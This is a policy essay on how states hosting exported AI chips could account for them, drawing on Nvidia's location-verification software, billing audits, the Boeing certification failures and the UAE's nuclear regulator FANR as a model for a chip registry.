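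Accountants check that a company's equipment exists, but only to the accuracy that investors need, so financial audits don't fill the gap. The 750 H100s that reach BIS's threshold for Chinese customers might cost $20 million. An auditor could reasonably treat that as too small to matter in the accounts of a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

A host could instead commission an audit in which an accounting firm matches the operator's serial numbers to the sellers' lists. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit outside auditors for export checks, but no such system exists yet.

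### Software that checks where a chip is

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, now named Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install. A small program on each server sends Nvidia data about the AI chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not the older Hopper generation that includes the H100, the software also performs attestation, in which the chip signs a description of itself with a built-in cryptographic key. Nvidia's servers verify the signature and compare the chip's firmware with a reference copy, daily or on request. A smuggler can print a false serial-number sticker, but would probably have to extract the key from a real chip to forge the signature.

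To estimate location, the software measures how long a chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

maximum distance = response time × 300 km ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. But the area within 750 kilometers of Johor includes Singapore and most of Sumatra, so the measurement would not show that the chip was still in Malaysia. A slow answer proves very little, because the message may have taken an indirect route.

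Operators can also cheat. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a fast private line can make a chip look closer than it is if the software assumes ordinary internet speeds. Someone who gained control of the server at the other end could also falsify the measurement. They still rate the method highly, partly because it is cheap. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

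On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. For comparison, the United States planned in 2025 to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE alone, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will apply.

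The software cannot detect a chip that is not running it. It would miss accelerators still in a crate, and a smuggler in Shanghai would not install it. Noticing missing chips therefore requires a registry of how many should be at each site. If the registry lists 4,096 accelerators at a site and 4,000 respond, an inspector can ask about the other 96. Without the registry, the inspector could not tell from the responses that any were missing. The published plans also mention BIS, not host governments, as the audience for the results. A host would have to ask for its own copy, preferably from Nvidia, because an operator could edit a report before passing it on.

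A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate is considering adding it to the annual defense bill. The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), which relays his account, adds that the bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies. If exporters mostly chose sworn statements, the law would add little to the records they already keep.

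### Landlords and tenants

The third view works best where one cloud company owns the building and the servers and rents out the computing power. The company's database covers everything in the halls, and its billing system links every machine to a customer. A host state that trusted the company could ask for a copy of these records and check a few entries.

Billing records are the operator's biggest advantage over both governments. To charge customers, a cloud company has to know who rented which accelerators and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that turn these records into a total for each customer:

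computing used = peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of accelerators

A customer that ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 60% of their peak speed would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could compare that figure with the hours on the bill. The method fails if the customer splits its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information. It also fails if the customer is a reseller, because the bill names only the reseller. The Vanguard USA, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia earlier told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. A partner can obey that limit only if it knows which customers are Chinese.

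A colocation operator can provide much less information. It knows which company rents each locked cage, how much power the cage draws, who entered it, and when trucks arrived at the dock. It generally has no serial numbers, because the servers belong to the tenant, and its contract may forbid staff to open the cage. Speedmatrix was a tenant of this kind. An audit of the operator could find no problems with its controls and still leave the tenant's chips uncounted.

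Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst who pointed to operators' confidentiality agreements, also said that nobody had previously required operators to disclose customer data, according to The Straits Times. He thought the risk of diversion was concentrated in AI facilities and colocation sites that use controlled American chips, particularly those with Chinese customers, rather than in conventional cloud data centers. The third view is therefore weakest where that risk is highest. A host state can avoid the confidentiality problem by making tenants report directly to the authority, so that the landlord never sees what they report.

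#### American companies in the UAE

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. The Star's figures are consistent with this, since G42 was to receive a fifth of the planned shipments. If the plan held, as many as 400,000 chips a year would go to companies with good inventory systems, and Washington could compel those companies to produce their records.

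That would make chips easier to account for in the UAE than in Malaysia, though it would remain difficult. G42 could still receive up to 100,000 chips a year, more than most data centers can hold. American companies can also be tenants, as OpenAI will be at the campus planned for Abu Dhabi. The chips' owner, their operator and the landlord may then be three different companies, and "owned and operated" doesn't specify which of them keeps the serial numbers. Sacks was also describing a plan, and the Emirati authorities would still need records of who received the chips that arrived.

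### What Boeing shows about relying on a stronger company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' staff to help it certify aircraft. It has too few engineers to check every part of a new design, so the law allows it to delegate. In 2009 it authorized Boeing to run a unit of Boeing employees who made safety findings on the FAA's behalf. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

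The delegated work included assessing MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it before the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

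The FAA could still legally demand documents from Boeing, but it could no longer judge Boeing's assessment independently because its engineers knew too little about MCAS to see what was missing. A review by American and foreign aviation authorities reached much the same conclusion in 2019. A House committee's 2020 report cited an internal survey of the Boeing employees who did the delegated work, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

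Congress reformed the system in December 2020, but delegation continued. The FAA must now approve each member of such units, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. Before it delegates work on critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That June, FAA administrator Michael Whitaker told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and too focused on paperwork audits. The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories.

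Chips would be easier for a host state to check than flight software. Matching a serial number to a list takes no engineering judgment, and an official could learn to do it in weeks. But the FAA lost track of a system Boeing had designed, despite decades of experience, and a new chip authority may employ nobody who has worked in a data hall. If its staff read only the operator's reports, they will not learn to recognize a false one. An operator's inventory manager who found 200 accelerators missing would also face the kind of pressure that Boeing's staff described.

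### The least a host must do itself

A host state can let operators keep the detailed records if it obtains shipment lists from suppliers, compares them with the operators' records, and inspects a sample of the machines in person.

The lists must come directly from the suppliers, since an operator that wants to hide a purchase will leave it out of any file it forwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use the same check, collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server makers to test whether sites had reported all their chips. Malaysia's trade minister has already urged Nvidia to be open about its buyers, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. Nvidia's list would help, but many of its chips go first to server makers, then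 to distributors and resellers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that smuggled chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). The host therefore also needs lists from the server makers and main distributors. It could refuse customs clearance to servers whose supplier has not sent a list.

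A server maker can supply this information quickly. On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg reported finding the Blackwell rack in Shanghai, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte had required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company did not name the Malaysian customer, but Malaysia could have identified the buyer itself if it had held Gigabyte's list.

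The host needs both the comparison and the sample. Suppose suppliers deliver 1,250 servers to an operator, which secretly sells 60. If it deletes the 60 from its register, the comparison exposes the gap, because the register lists only 1,190. If it leaves them in, the two lists agree and only a visit can reveal the fraud. With 4.8% of the listed servers missing, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

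The inspectors should choose the serial numbers themselves on the morning of the visit, from the suppliers' list. They should read each number from the running machine as well as from the label, and use attestation where the chip supports it. They should also pick some servers on the floor, including any in crates, and look them up in the lists to find machines that arrived through an unreported seller. At a colocation site they would have to repeat this for each tenant, so the workload depends on the number of tenants as well as chips.

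The right to enter has to be in law, because an operator can withdraw its consent. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, after which Nvidia stopped selling to it. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed his claim to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If Nvidia had given Malaysia a list of the serial numbers it checked, the ministry could have tested Huang's claim.

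Between visits, the host could ask owners to send in particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or commercial office. A host could use a customs office instead. This would spare inspectors a trip, and the short deadline would leave little time to bring a chip back from abroad. Staff would need secure storage and enough training to spot a swapped serial number.

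Operators should have a fixed period to account for any server they cannot produce, by providing a return number, a buyer's receipt or a certificate of destruction. If they fail, the host state should send the serial number to the manufacturer, which can raise an alert if anyone asks for a warranty repair on it.

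## Can a wealthy state build a regulator from nothing?

Even if operators keep the detailed records, a host state needs an authority that can demand suppliers' lists, enter server rooms and punish companies that lie. No chip host has such an authority yet, and the case for letting hosts keep the accounts depends on whether they can create one in time. The most encouraging precedent is the UAE, which in 2008 had no nuclear power plant and no agency able to regulate one. Its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) now oversees four reactors at Barakah, and the IAEA trusts the country's nuclear accounts enough to inspect less often.

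### From a policy paper to four reactors

Emirati officials started work on a nuclear policy in 2006 and spent 11 months consulting people at home, possible supplier countries and the IAEA. The cabinet adopted the policy in April 2008. The government promised to follow IAEA standards and maintain "complete operational transparency". It also gave up uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing, both of which can produce material for a bomb. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), a review of the country's nuclear regulator, FANR, by 13 senior regulators, gives this history.

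The government began building the regulator before it had a nuclear law. The Executive Affairs Authority, an Abu Dhabi government office, developed both the future regulator and the future plant owner in-house, following a strategy document called the "Roadmap to Success", according to the UAE Government's *1st National Report on Measures Taken by the United Arab Emirates* (2010). This was an odd start for a regulator that was supposed to be independent. The nuclear law of September 2009 separated the two and made the regulator, FANR, a body with its own finances and no ties to anyone promoting nuclear power.

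Officials had revised a draft of the law after comments from the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The law requires anyone working with nuclear or radioactive material to have a license from FANR. FANR's inspectors may enter any relevant site at any time. The operator must provide any information FANR considers necessary, including proprietary information and information about suppliers. A chip law with these three provisions would remove most of the obstacles inspectors would face with a tenant like Speedmatrix.

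The UAE's agreement with the United States took effect on 17 December 2009. In return for access to American nuclear technology, the UAE committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access than the basic safeguards agreement. Ten days later the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), a state company that Abu Dhabi had just set up, chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors.

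FANR's first director general, William Travers, had been the senior staff manager at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He answered to an all-Emirati board, which decides on licenses. Experienced regulators, mostly from abroad, did the early work and trained young Emirati recruits.

By August 2010, 11 months after the law, FANR had 14 regulations in draft, including one on safeguards and material accounting. It could write them so quickly because it drew on IAEA standards, which the law requires it to take into account, and borrowed heavily from American rules. Korean regulations resemble the American ones, so a Korean reactor fitted the Emirati rules with little adjustment. ENEC could also base its later application to operate the plant on a plant that Korea had already licensed, and FANR required an independent check of every departure from that design. Its reviewers could then concentrate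 on the differences at Barakah.

FANR issued its early licenses quickly and its later ones slowly. In February 2010 it licensed ENEC to select a site, and that July it licensed ENEC to prepare the site. ENEC applied to build the first two reactors in December 2010 and received a license in July 2012. Contractors did about half of that review, or about 18 person-years of work, so the whole review took about 36 person-years. ENEC applied to operate the same two reactors on 26 March 2015. FANR licensed unit 1 on 16 February 2020, almost five years later, according to the UAE Government's *United Arab Emirates Fourth National Report Under the Joint Convention*.

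Barakah's unit 1 began commercial operation in April 2021 and unit 4 in September 2024. The plant generates about 40 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's electricity. In May 2026 a drone strike set fire to a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and unit 3 temporarily lost its outside power supply. The UAE asked the IAEA to review the response, and a team of six spent eight days at the plant. They judged both the plant's actions and FANR's oversight effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). The team also recommended better coordination among the bodies responsible for safety and security. FANR had eight resident inspectors at the plant in June, according to WAM's *FANR Director-General visits Barakah Nuclear Power Plant, highlights continuous regulatory oversight* (2026).

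### Staff and budget

FANR had 128 employees at the end of September 2011, two years after the law. The table's figures for 2018 and 2022 come from FANR's annual reports, as summarized by Emirates 24/7 and by TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*. The later figures come from press briefings covered by Rasheed, in *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, and by Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

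| Date | FANR staff | Reactors in commercial operation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 128 | 0 |
| 2018 | 241 | 0 |
| 2022 | 248 | 2 |
| Early 2025 | 254 | 4 |
| Early 2026 | 245 | 4 |

Almost all of FANR's staff growth came before any reactor ran. It needed people to write rules and review applications, and when that work shrank, it could take on inspections with about the same number of staff. Under the 2011 plans, the departments for nuclear safety and radiation safety were to grow from 56 people between them to 105 by the end of 2013. The IAEA's reviewers noticed many vacancies.

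A chip authority would also have to hire ahead of its workload. But its staff might have to keep growing, because each new tenant adds a set of accounts, whereas Barakah will probably have the same four reactors for decades.

FANR's budget follows a three-year plan. Its managers put a cost on every activity, and the Department of Finance reviews the plan in some detail and can adjust it during the three years. By 2011 FANR's board had approved a proposal to raise most of the money from license fees. Fees would suit states that host AI chips, where the companies are rich and the ministries are short of inspectors. But regulators should charge by site or floor space, because a fee on each accelerator would give operators another reason to leave some out of their declarations.

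### How FANR keeps the accounts

Until its nuclear program advanced, the UAE, like Saudi Arabia, had a small quantities protocol. FANR had to replace this with full accounting while it was still hiring. It recruited people with safeguards and export-control experience early, paid software companies to build its information systems, and met IAEA staff regularly to agree on what they needed. Al Shehhi and Brion write in *UAE Safeguards Implementation* that a state needs good information management to send the IAEA timely, correct and complete reports.

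Anyone who holds nuclear material in the UAE needs a license from FANR, which keeps a register of the material, its holders and its users. To find holders, FANR worked with federal and local customs, the economic departments that register businesses, the free zones and the civil aviation authority. A chip registry in the UAE would need help from nearly all the same offices.

FANR used the register to prepare the country's initial inventory. In May 2017 the IAEA verified that the inventory was correct and complete, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA verifies UAE nuclear material inventory* (2017). This means that the declared material was what the UAE said it was and that nothing was left out. An opening inventory of chips would have to meet both standards. The IAEA verified the inventory almost three years before the operator could load fuel into a reactor, so the accounts were ready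 before most of the material had to be tracked.

Keeping the accounts for the plant itself is fairly simple. Each of its four reactors holds 241 fuel assemblies, bundles of fuel rods weighing more than half a ton each, and refueling replaces roughly a third of them every 18 months. The plant therefore needs around 200 new assemblies a year. At the failure rate cited by Avellar and Grunewald, a data center with 50,000 accelerators would replace about that many accelerators a year because of faults alone. One company, KEPCO Nuclear Fuel, made the fuel for the plant's first 12 cycles and will supply six more, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026). FANR therefore has a single supplier's figures to compare with the plant's.

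#### What outside reviewers found

The UAE often invited reviewers, hosting ten major IAEA missions in ten years, according to the IAEA. The UAE Government's *National Progress Report* records that an ISSAS team reviewed the country's safeguards, including nuclear accounting and export control, in May 2014. The state decides whether to publish the findings of such a mission. The timing is instructive because the team came three years before the IAEA verified the initial inventory, when FANR could still easily change its procedures.

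In the 2011 review, which covered safety regulation, the reviewers praised FANR's independence and its use of international standards but called for many improvements. They warned FANR not to become too dependent on key individuals. They also found that emergency agencies had not agreed on their roles and that nobody was responsible for recovering radioactive sources that had lost their owners. At a follow-up mission in 2015, the IAEA judged that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings. The IAEA warns against using the number of findings to rank regulators, but the share that a country fixes is some evidence of whether it takes criticism seriously. In 2018, another team reviewed whether the country was ready to operate the plant and made ten recommendations and seven suggestions, according to Technical Review Middle East's *IAEA reviews the UAE's nuclear development*.

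The best evidence about the accounts is the IAEA's conclusion from its own inspections. In 2023 it reached its "broader conclusion" for the UAE, meaning that it had found no sign of diverted nuclear material or of undeclared material or activities. Aletihad reported that the IAEA reached the same conclusion in 2025 for the third year running. According to Aletihad, the IAEA could then apply "integrated safeguards", under which it inspects less often. FANR earned the less frequent inspections through years of accurate reports, and they save both FANR and the operator some work. The exporting state could offer a similar reward for chips by doing fewer checks on hosts whose accounts had matched its figures for several years.

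The UAE is now one of the countries with a support program for IAEA safeguards, through which they provide money, training, technology or experts (IAEA, *New United Arab Emirates Member State Support Programme to Aid Nuclear Verification*). Under COMPASS, FANR helped Bangladesh review its controls on nuclear imports and exports. So the UAE has a government agency whose staff know how to set up a national accounting system and have taught it abroad.

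### Criticism and replies

In 2011 ENEC expected unit 1 to start commercial operation on 1 May 2017 and all four units to be finished by 2020, but it missed both dates by about four years. ENEC said in 2017 that it wanted more time for international assessments and for its operators to become proficient. The delay was expensive, but it is a mildly good sign about the regulator, because evidently nobody forced the license through. The 2011 reviewers had asked FANR's managers what would happen if FANR was not satisfied in time, and the managers were certain they would not compromise safety to meet the schedule.

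The postponement at Barakah is weaker evidence of FANR's independence than it looks, because ENEC announced the delay itself. The public record does not show FANR refusing a state company something the company badly wanted, so we cannot infer from Barakah whether an Emirati regulator would stand up to G42.

Other critics doubt that the program has kept its promise of complete transparency. Late in 2018 the trade press reported that the builders had found voids in the concrete of a containment building, the structure meant to hold in radiation after an accident. The IAEA's reviewers had noticed a legal gap in 2011, when applicants could appeal a decision of FANR's board only to the board itself and the reviewers could find no way for anyone else to appeal. FANR does publish its regulations and ask for comments on drafts, and the IAEA's 2011 report is public, including its criticisms. Hardly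 any chip arrangement discussed so far has been as open.

Neighboring Qatar also objected, writing to the IAEA in 2019 that Barakah was a serious threat to the region. It argued that a radioactive plume could reach Doha within 5 to 13 hours and a leak could ruin the seawater that Gulf countries depend on for drinking water. The UAE replied that it was committed to the highest standards of safety. The two governments had broken off relations in 2017, so politics may explain some of Qatar's complaint, but the worry about water is reasonable. Paul Dorfman, a British nuclear researcher, argued the same year that the reactors lacked safety features common in new European designs, such as a basin to catch molten fuel, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved a version of the design in 2018.

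Qatar at least had somewhere to send its letter. A government that believes a neighbor's data centers are leaking chips does not.

### What made it easier

FANR had advantages that a chip authority would lack. The table compares Barakah with the data centers, using figures from Malaysia where those are better documented. The companies themselves reported the data-center build times.

| | Barakah | AI data centers |
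|---|---|---|
| Sites | One | 55 in operation in Malaysia in November 2026 |
| Companies to license | One operator | Every landlord, tenant and distributor that holds chips |
| Supply | One fuel maker | Several server makers and many resellers |
| Time to build | Eight years from the start of construction to unit 1's start-up | 122 days for the first stage of xAI's Colossus in Memphis; about 18 months planned for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi AI campus |
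| Position when the regulator started | No reactor, and none allowed without a license | Chips already installed and running |

FANR took nearly 19 months to review the construction application, about as long as the Abu Dhabi campus was planned to take from announcement to first operation. Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start in powering AI* (2026) quotes Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of G42's cloud company Core42, as saying that the country would have needed more than ten years to build nuclear power for the campus from scratch. Al Kaissi worked on the 2009 agreement with Washington from the UAE's embassy there, so he knows how the UAE earned trust in its nuclear program, and he now runs a company whose chips a registry would have to count.

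Whether a regulator is ready before the industry starts matters as much as how quickly it is built. ENEC could not pour concrete for a reactor until FANR agreed, so if FANR was slow, the worst result was delay. If a chip authority takes five years to get ready, tenants will have installed, replaced and resold several generations of hardware by then. The authority's strongest equivalent to FANR's veto would be at the border, where customs could hold any shipment of accelerators whose importer has no license. This would work from the first day for new chips but would not cover those already in the country.

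FANR could also learn from experienced regulators. It signed a cooperation arrangement with Korea's nuclear safety institute in May 2010 for training and advice, and another with the Korean body responsible for non-proliferation and control in March 2011. These agencies had already regulated the kind of plant that Korea was selling. The United States sells most of the chips but has no registry of its own to use as a basis for teaching others, and BIS staff know about licensing and investigations rather than periodic counts.

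The UAE also had a motive to build a nuclear regulator. It had a safeguards agreement to fulfill, and it needed American and Korean cooperation to get its nuclear plant. It agreed to the conditions before it received anything. The chip hosts already have much of what they want, and the conditions Washington attached to the UAE's chip purchases were unpublished at first and looser later.

#### Reasons to think chips would be quicker

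The comparison overstates, in one respect, how hard a chip registry would be to build, because FANR spent most of its time on safety. The 36 person-years and the five-year license review dealt with whether a reactor could melt down, a risk that servers don't pose. A registry needs lawyers, accountants, inspectors and programmers, but far fewer engineers. FANR's accounting work was a smaller job and had less to do with the long delays.

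FANR's work on radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industrial gauges, is a closer match to chip accounting than Barakah is, because the sources are portable, spread among many small holders, and sometimes lost. In 2006 the IAEA found that an Emirati law had named five regulators for radiation sources without defining their roles, and that the rules did not cover government users. Malaysia's information about chips is similarly spread among the trade ministry, customs and the investment authority. The UAE solved its problem in 2009 by giving the whole job to FANR.

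Even with that authority, FANR's managers still described licensing the existing users as a major task more than two years after the law. FANR has since set up an electronic licensing system that connects licenses with inspections, imports, exports and inventories. Anyone planning a chip registry should talk to the officials who licensed the existing users before talking to those who licensed the reactors, because the first group knows how to bring hundreds of organizations that are already operating into a new system.

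### What a chip registry could copy

The times below run from the nuclear law of September 2009 unless the table gives another starting point.

| Part of the UAE's system | Time taken | Version for chips |
|---|---|---|
| A small team inside an existing government office, at work before the law | 17 months, from the policy paper to the law | Staff borrowed from customs, the trade ministry and the nuclear regulator |
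| One authority with power to license, enter sites and demand suppliers' data | The same 17 months, including comments from abroad | The same powers, extended to tenants and distributors |
| First license | 5 months | License for each importer and holder |
| Rules adapted from other countries' texts | 11 months for 14 drafts | A few pages on what to count, when to report and how to scrap, adapted from nuclear accounting |
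| A working staff | 2 years for 128 people, 9 years for 241 | A smaller staff, mostly inspectors and data specialists |
| Outside review of the accounting system | 4 years and 8 months | Review in the first year, after a self-assessment |
| Opening inventory that outsiders have verified | 7 years and 8 months | Declaration by serial number, checked against sellers' lists |
| Outside confirmation that nothing is missing from the accounts | About 14 years | No body exists to give it |

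A chip host could do the first four in about the same time, and perhaps faster, because the rules are shorter. But it would have to do the rest in a different order. FANR could leave the inventory until 2017 because the country had little nuclear material before the plant's fuel was due. Malaysia and the Gulf states have been importing accelerators for years, so they would have to demand the opening declaration while they write the rules, with staff who have never done a count.

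## Can a regulator depend on foreign staff and contractors?

A state whose officials have never counted chips can hire people from abroad who have done similar work. Gulf governments often recruit this way, and the UAE can hardly avoid it, because citizens made up about 12% of its population according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2016). Hiring abroad gets work done quickly, but it is less clear that outsiders should trust a regulator whose experts depend on the host government for their jobs and visas.

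### How FANR replaced its foreign staff

The UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, relied on experienced foreigners at first and trained Emiratis to take over. In August 2010, when it had about 100 employees, 38 Emiratis were studying abroad for degrees under its training program, according to the UAE government (2010). By late 2011, the nuclear program was supporting 166 students, who had to work for five years afterwards at either FANR or ENEC, the state company that FANR regulates. The two offered comparable terms, so FANR could compete with ENEC for graduates.

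The IAEA's reviewers wrote in 2011 that the high proportion of expatriates solved FANR's problem for the time being but was "also a vulnerability". They wanted Emiratis to hold more of the senior technical posts, but thought that replacing every foreigner was neither realistic nor desirable, because expertise from abroad was valuable.

The table's figures for the Emirati share of FANR's staff come from Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce* for 2016; Emirates 24/7 for 2018; Lokmat Times' *Emiratis represent 74 per cent of FANR’s workforce* (2023) for 2022; Rasheed for early 2025; and Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026) for February 2026. The last column is calculated from these shares and FANR's total staff.

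| Date | Emirati share of staff | Foreign staff, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 62% | Total staff not reported |
| 2018 | 66% | 82 |
| 2022 | 74% | 64 |
| Early 2025 | 76% | 61 |
| February 2026 | 79% | 51 |

These shares cover every kind of job, and nationals may fill administrative posts sooner than technical ones. The UAE government's undated web page *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy* counted 79 Emiratis in nuclear functions when FANR employed roughly 176 Emiratis in all. The Emirati share of nuclear inspectors, 78% by February 2026, is therefore the most useful figure for judging the handover.

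The top job took longer to pass to an Emirati, almost 17 years. William Travers, the American who became the first director general, began work on the Emirati regulator in 2008, according to MEED's *William Travers* (2013). His successor, Christer Viktorsson, had spent ten years as deputy head of Sweden's nuclear regulator. In June 2026 the UAE's president appointed Hamad Al Kaabi to the post, an Emirati with two nuclear engineering degrees from Purdue University in the United States. Al Kaabi had been deputy chairman of FANR's board since 2009, according to Gulf News' *Long-time FANR architect takes helm of UAE nuclear regulatory body*.

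Other Gulf bodies filled their top jobs with nationals sooner. At Abu Dhabi Airports (2016), which runs airports rather than regulating them, nationals held 82% of higher management posts in 2015 but made up 50% of the workforce.

A chip registry could probably hand over its work to nationals faster than FANR did, because its inspectors need far less training than reactor engineers. But it needs experts at the start, for the opening inventory, when it will have the fewest trained nationals.

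### What the contractors did

Foreign firms also worked for FANR under contract. The UAE government said these firms would help write regulations, review technical questions and take part in inspections until enough Emiratis had qualified. A British firm helped FANR check the quality of construction, according to The National's *UK firm signed up to help nuclear projects*.

In 2011 FANR expected its staff and three consortia of contractors to share the review of ENEC's construction application equally. The review was planned to take 36 person-years. According to slides from ICTP, an Italian physics center that runs a nuclear management school with the IAEA, more than 200 FANR staff and international experts spent over 150 person-years on it. The slides do not count staff and contractors separately, so the contractors' final share is unknown.

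The IAEA asks whether a regulator can act as an "intelligent customer", meaning it understands the subject well enough to tell good advice from bad. FANR's senior staff assessed the contractors' work, and its own employees were responsible for the final safety reports. It also had a chief scientist to settle disputes between experts. The reviewers were satisfied with these arrangements but reminded FANR to keep monitoring its contractors.

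FANR also made bidders identify possible conflicts of interest and required consultants by contract to disclose any new ones immediately. A similar clause would be useful for chips, but it might not be enough. Suppose a host state hires an accounting firm to compare a cloud company's servers with the sellers' lists, and the firm earns ten times as much from the cloud company for other work. The ministry would learn of the conflict but might have no other qualified firm to hire. The ministry would do better to exclude any firm that has recently worked for the company to be inspected. If that rules out every large firm, it could use its own staff for that company and contractors for the others.

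### Whether a foreign official can refuse a powerful company

Apart from speed, the best argument for foreign regulators is that they are outsiders. They bring the standards of an established agency and are unlikely to have relatives in the companies they inspect. This matters in a country with few citizens, where the people who run the regulator and the people who run the largest companies may well know each other. Foreigners with a reputation at home can also resume their careers there after a dispute.

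But most foreigners in the Gulf need an employer to stay in the country. An inspector who reports that a state-backed company has lost 300 accelerators may risk his home and his children's school places as well as his job. Even without taking a bribe, he could become less useful by accepting the company's explanation a little too readily.

Dubai provides an early example from financial regulation. Its new financial free zone recruited Phillip Thorpe, a former British regulator, as the first chief executive of the Dubai Financial Services Authority. In June 2004, a few months before the zone opened, Dubai removed both Thorpe and Ian Hay Davison, the chairman of the authority's regulatory council. According to press reports at the time, they had raised concerns about the regulator's independence and about property deals in the zone. The case supports both sides of the argument. The two men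 spoke up, as supporters of foreign regulators would hope, and their standing in London helped make the dispute public. But they lost their jobs, which may have discouraged their successors from raising similar concerns.

Academic research on foreign experts in the region is also discouraging. *Adviser to the King* (2019), by the political scientist Calvert Jones, combines fieldwork in the Gulf monarchies with three experiments. The fieldwork suggested that hired experts made rulers overconfident and encouraged them to believe in shortcuts to building a state. In the experiments, experts' involvement reduced public support for reforms. Jones studied policy advisers rather than inspectors, who have less opportunity to flatter anyone when they compare serial numbers. But hiring a few famous regulators to run a chip registry could be the same kind of shortcut if they had no power to enter server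 rooms.

FANR's law gives its leaders some protection from dismissal. Only the cabinet can remove board members, and only for reasons defined in the law, which also sets out the grounds for replacing the director general. Board members may not take part in the activities that FANR regulates. The government's description of the law includes no similar protection for inspectors. The all-Emirati board also decides on licenses, so foreign staff can recommend a refusal but cannot issue one. The decision therefore stays with people who are accountable in the UAE, but outsiders might never learn of it if the board overruled a foreign expert.

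A registry would also hold sensitive information. FANR sorts its documents into four levels, from public to top secret. A government might reasonably hesitate to give a foreign contractor a complete list of where the country's accelerators are and who rents them. But an inspector can work from the serial numbers for a single site, and the authority can give him those on the morning of his visit, which reduces the chance that he warns the company.

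### What people take with them

When foreign experts leave, the regulator loses any knowledge they didn't write down. Viktorsson joined FANR in 2009 as deputy director general to help set up its regulatory system, and returned as director general in June 2015, according to World Utilities Congress' *Christer Viktorsson*. He had left by 2013, when he described himself in *Role of the Regulatory Authority* as FANR's former deputy director general (Viktorsson, 2013). FANR therefore lost one of its founding managers within about four years, while it was overseeing the construction of its first reactors, and was fortunate to get him back.

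FANR has announced how many Emiratis it hired but not how many left. The number of Emiratis on its staff rose by about 25 between 2018 and 2022, yet it hired 22 in 2022 alone. If it hired that many in each of the four years, about 63 must have left, or roughly 9% of its Emirati staff a year. This estimate is rough, and some of those people may have retired or moved to other government jobs, but it suggests that a regulator still loses staff after replacing foreigners with nationals.

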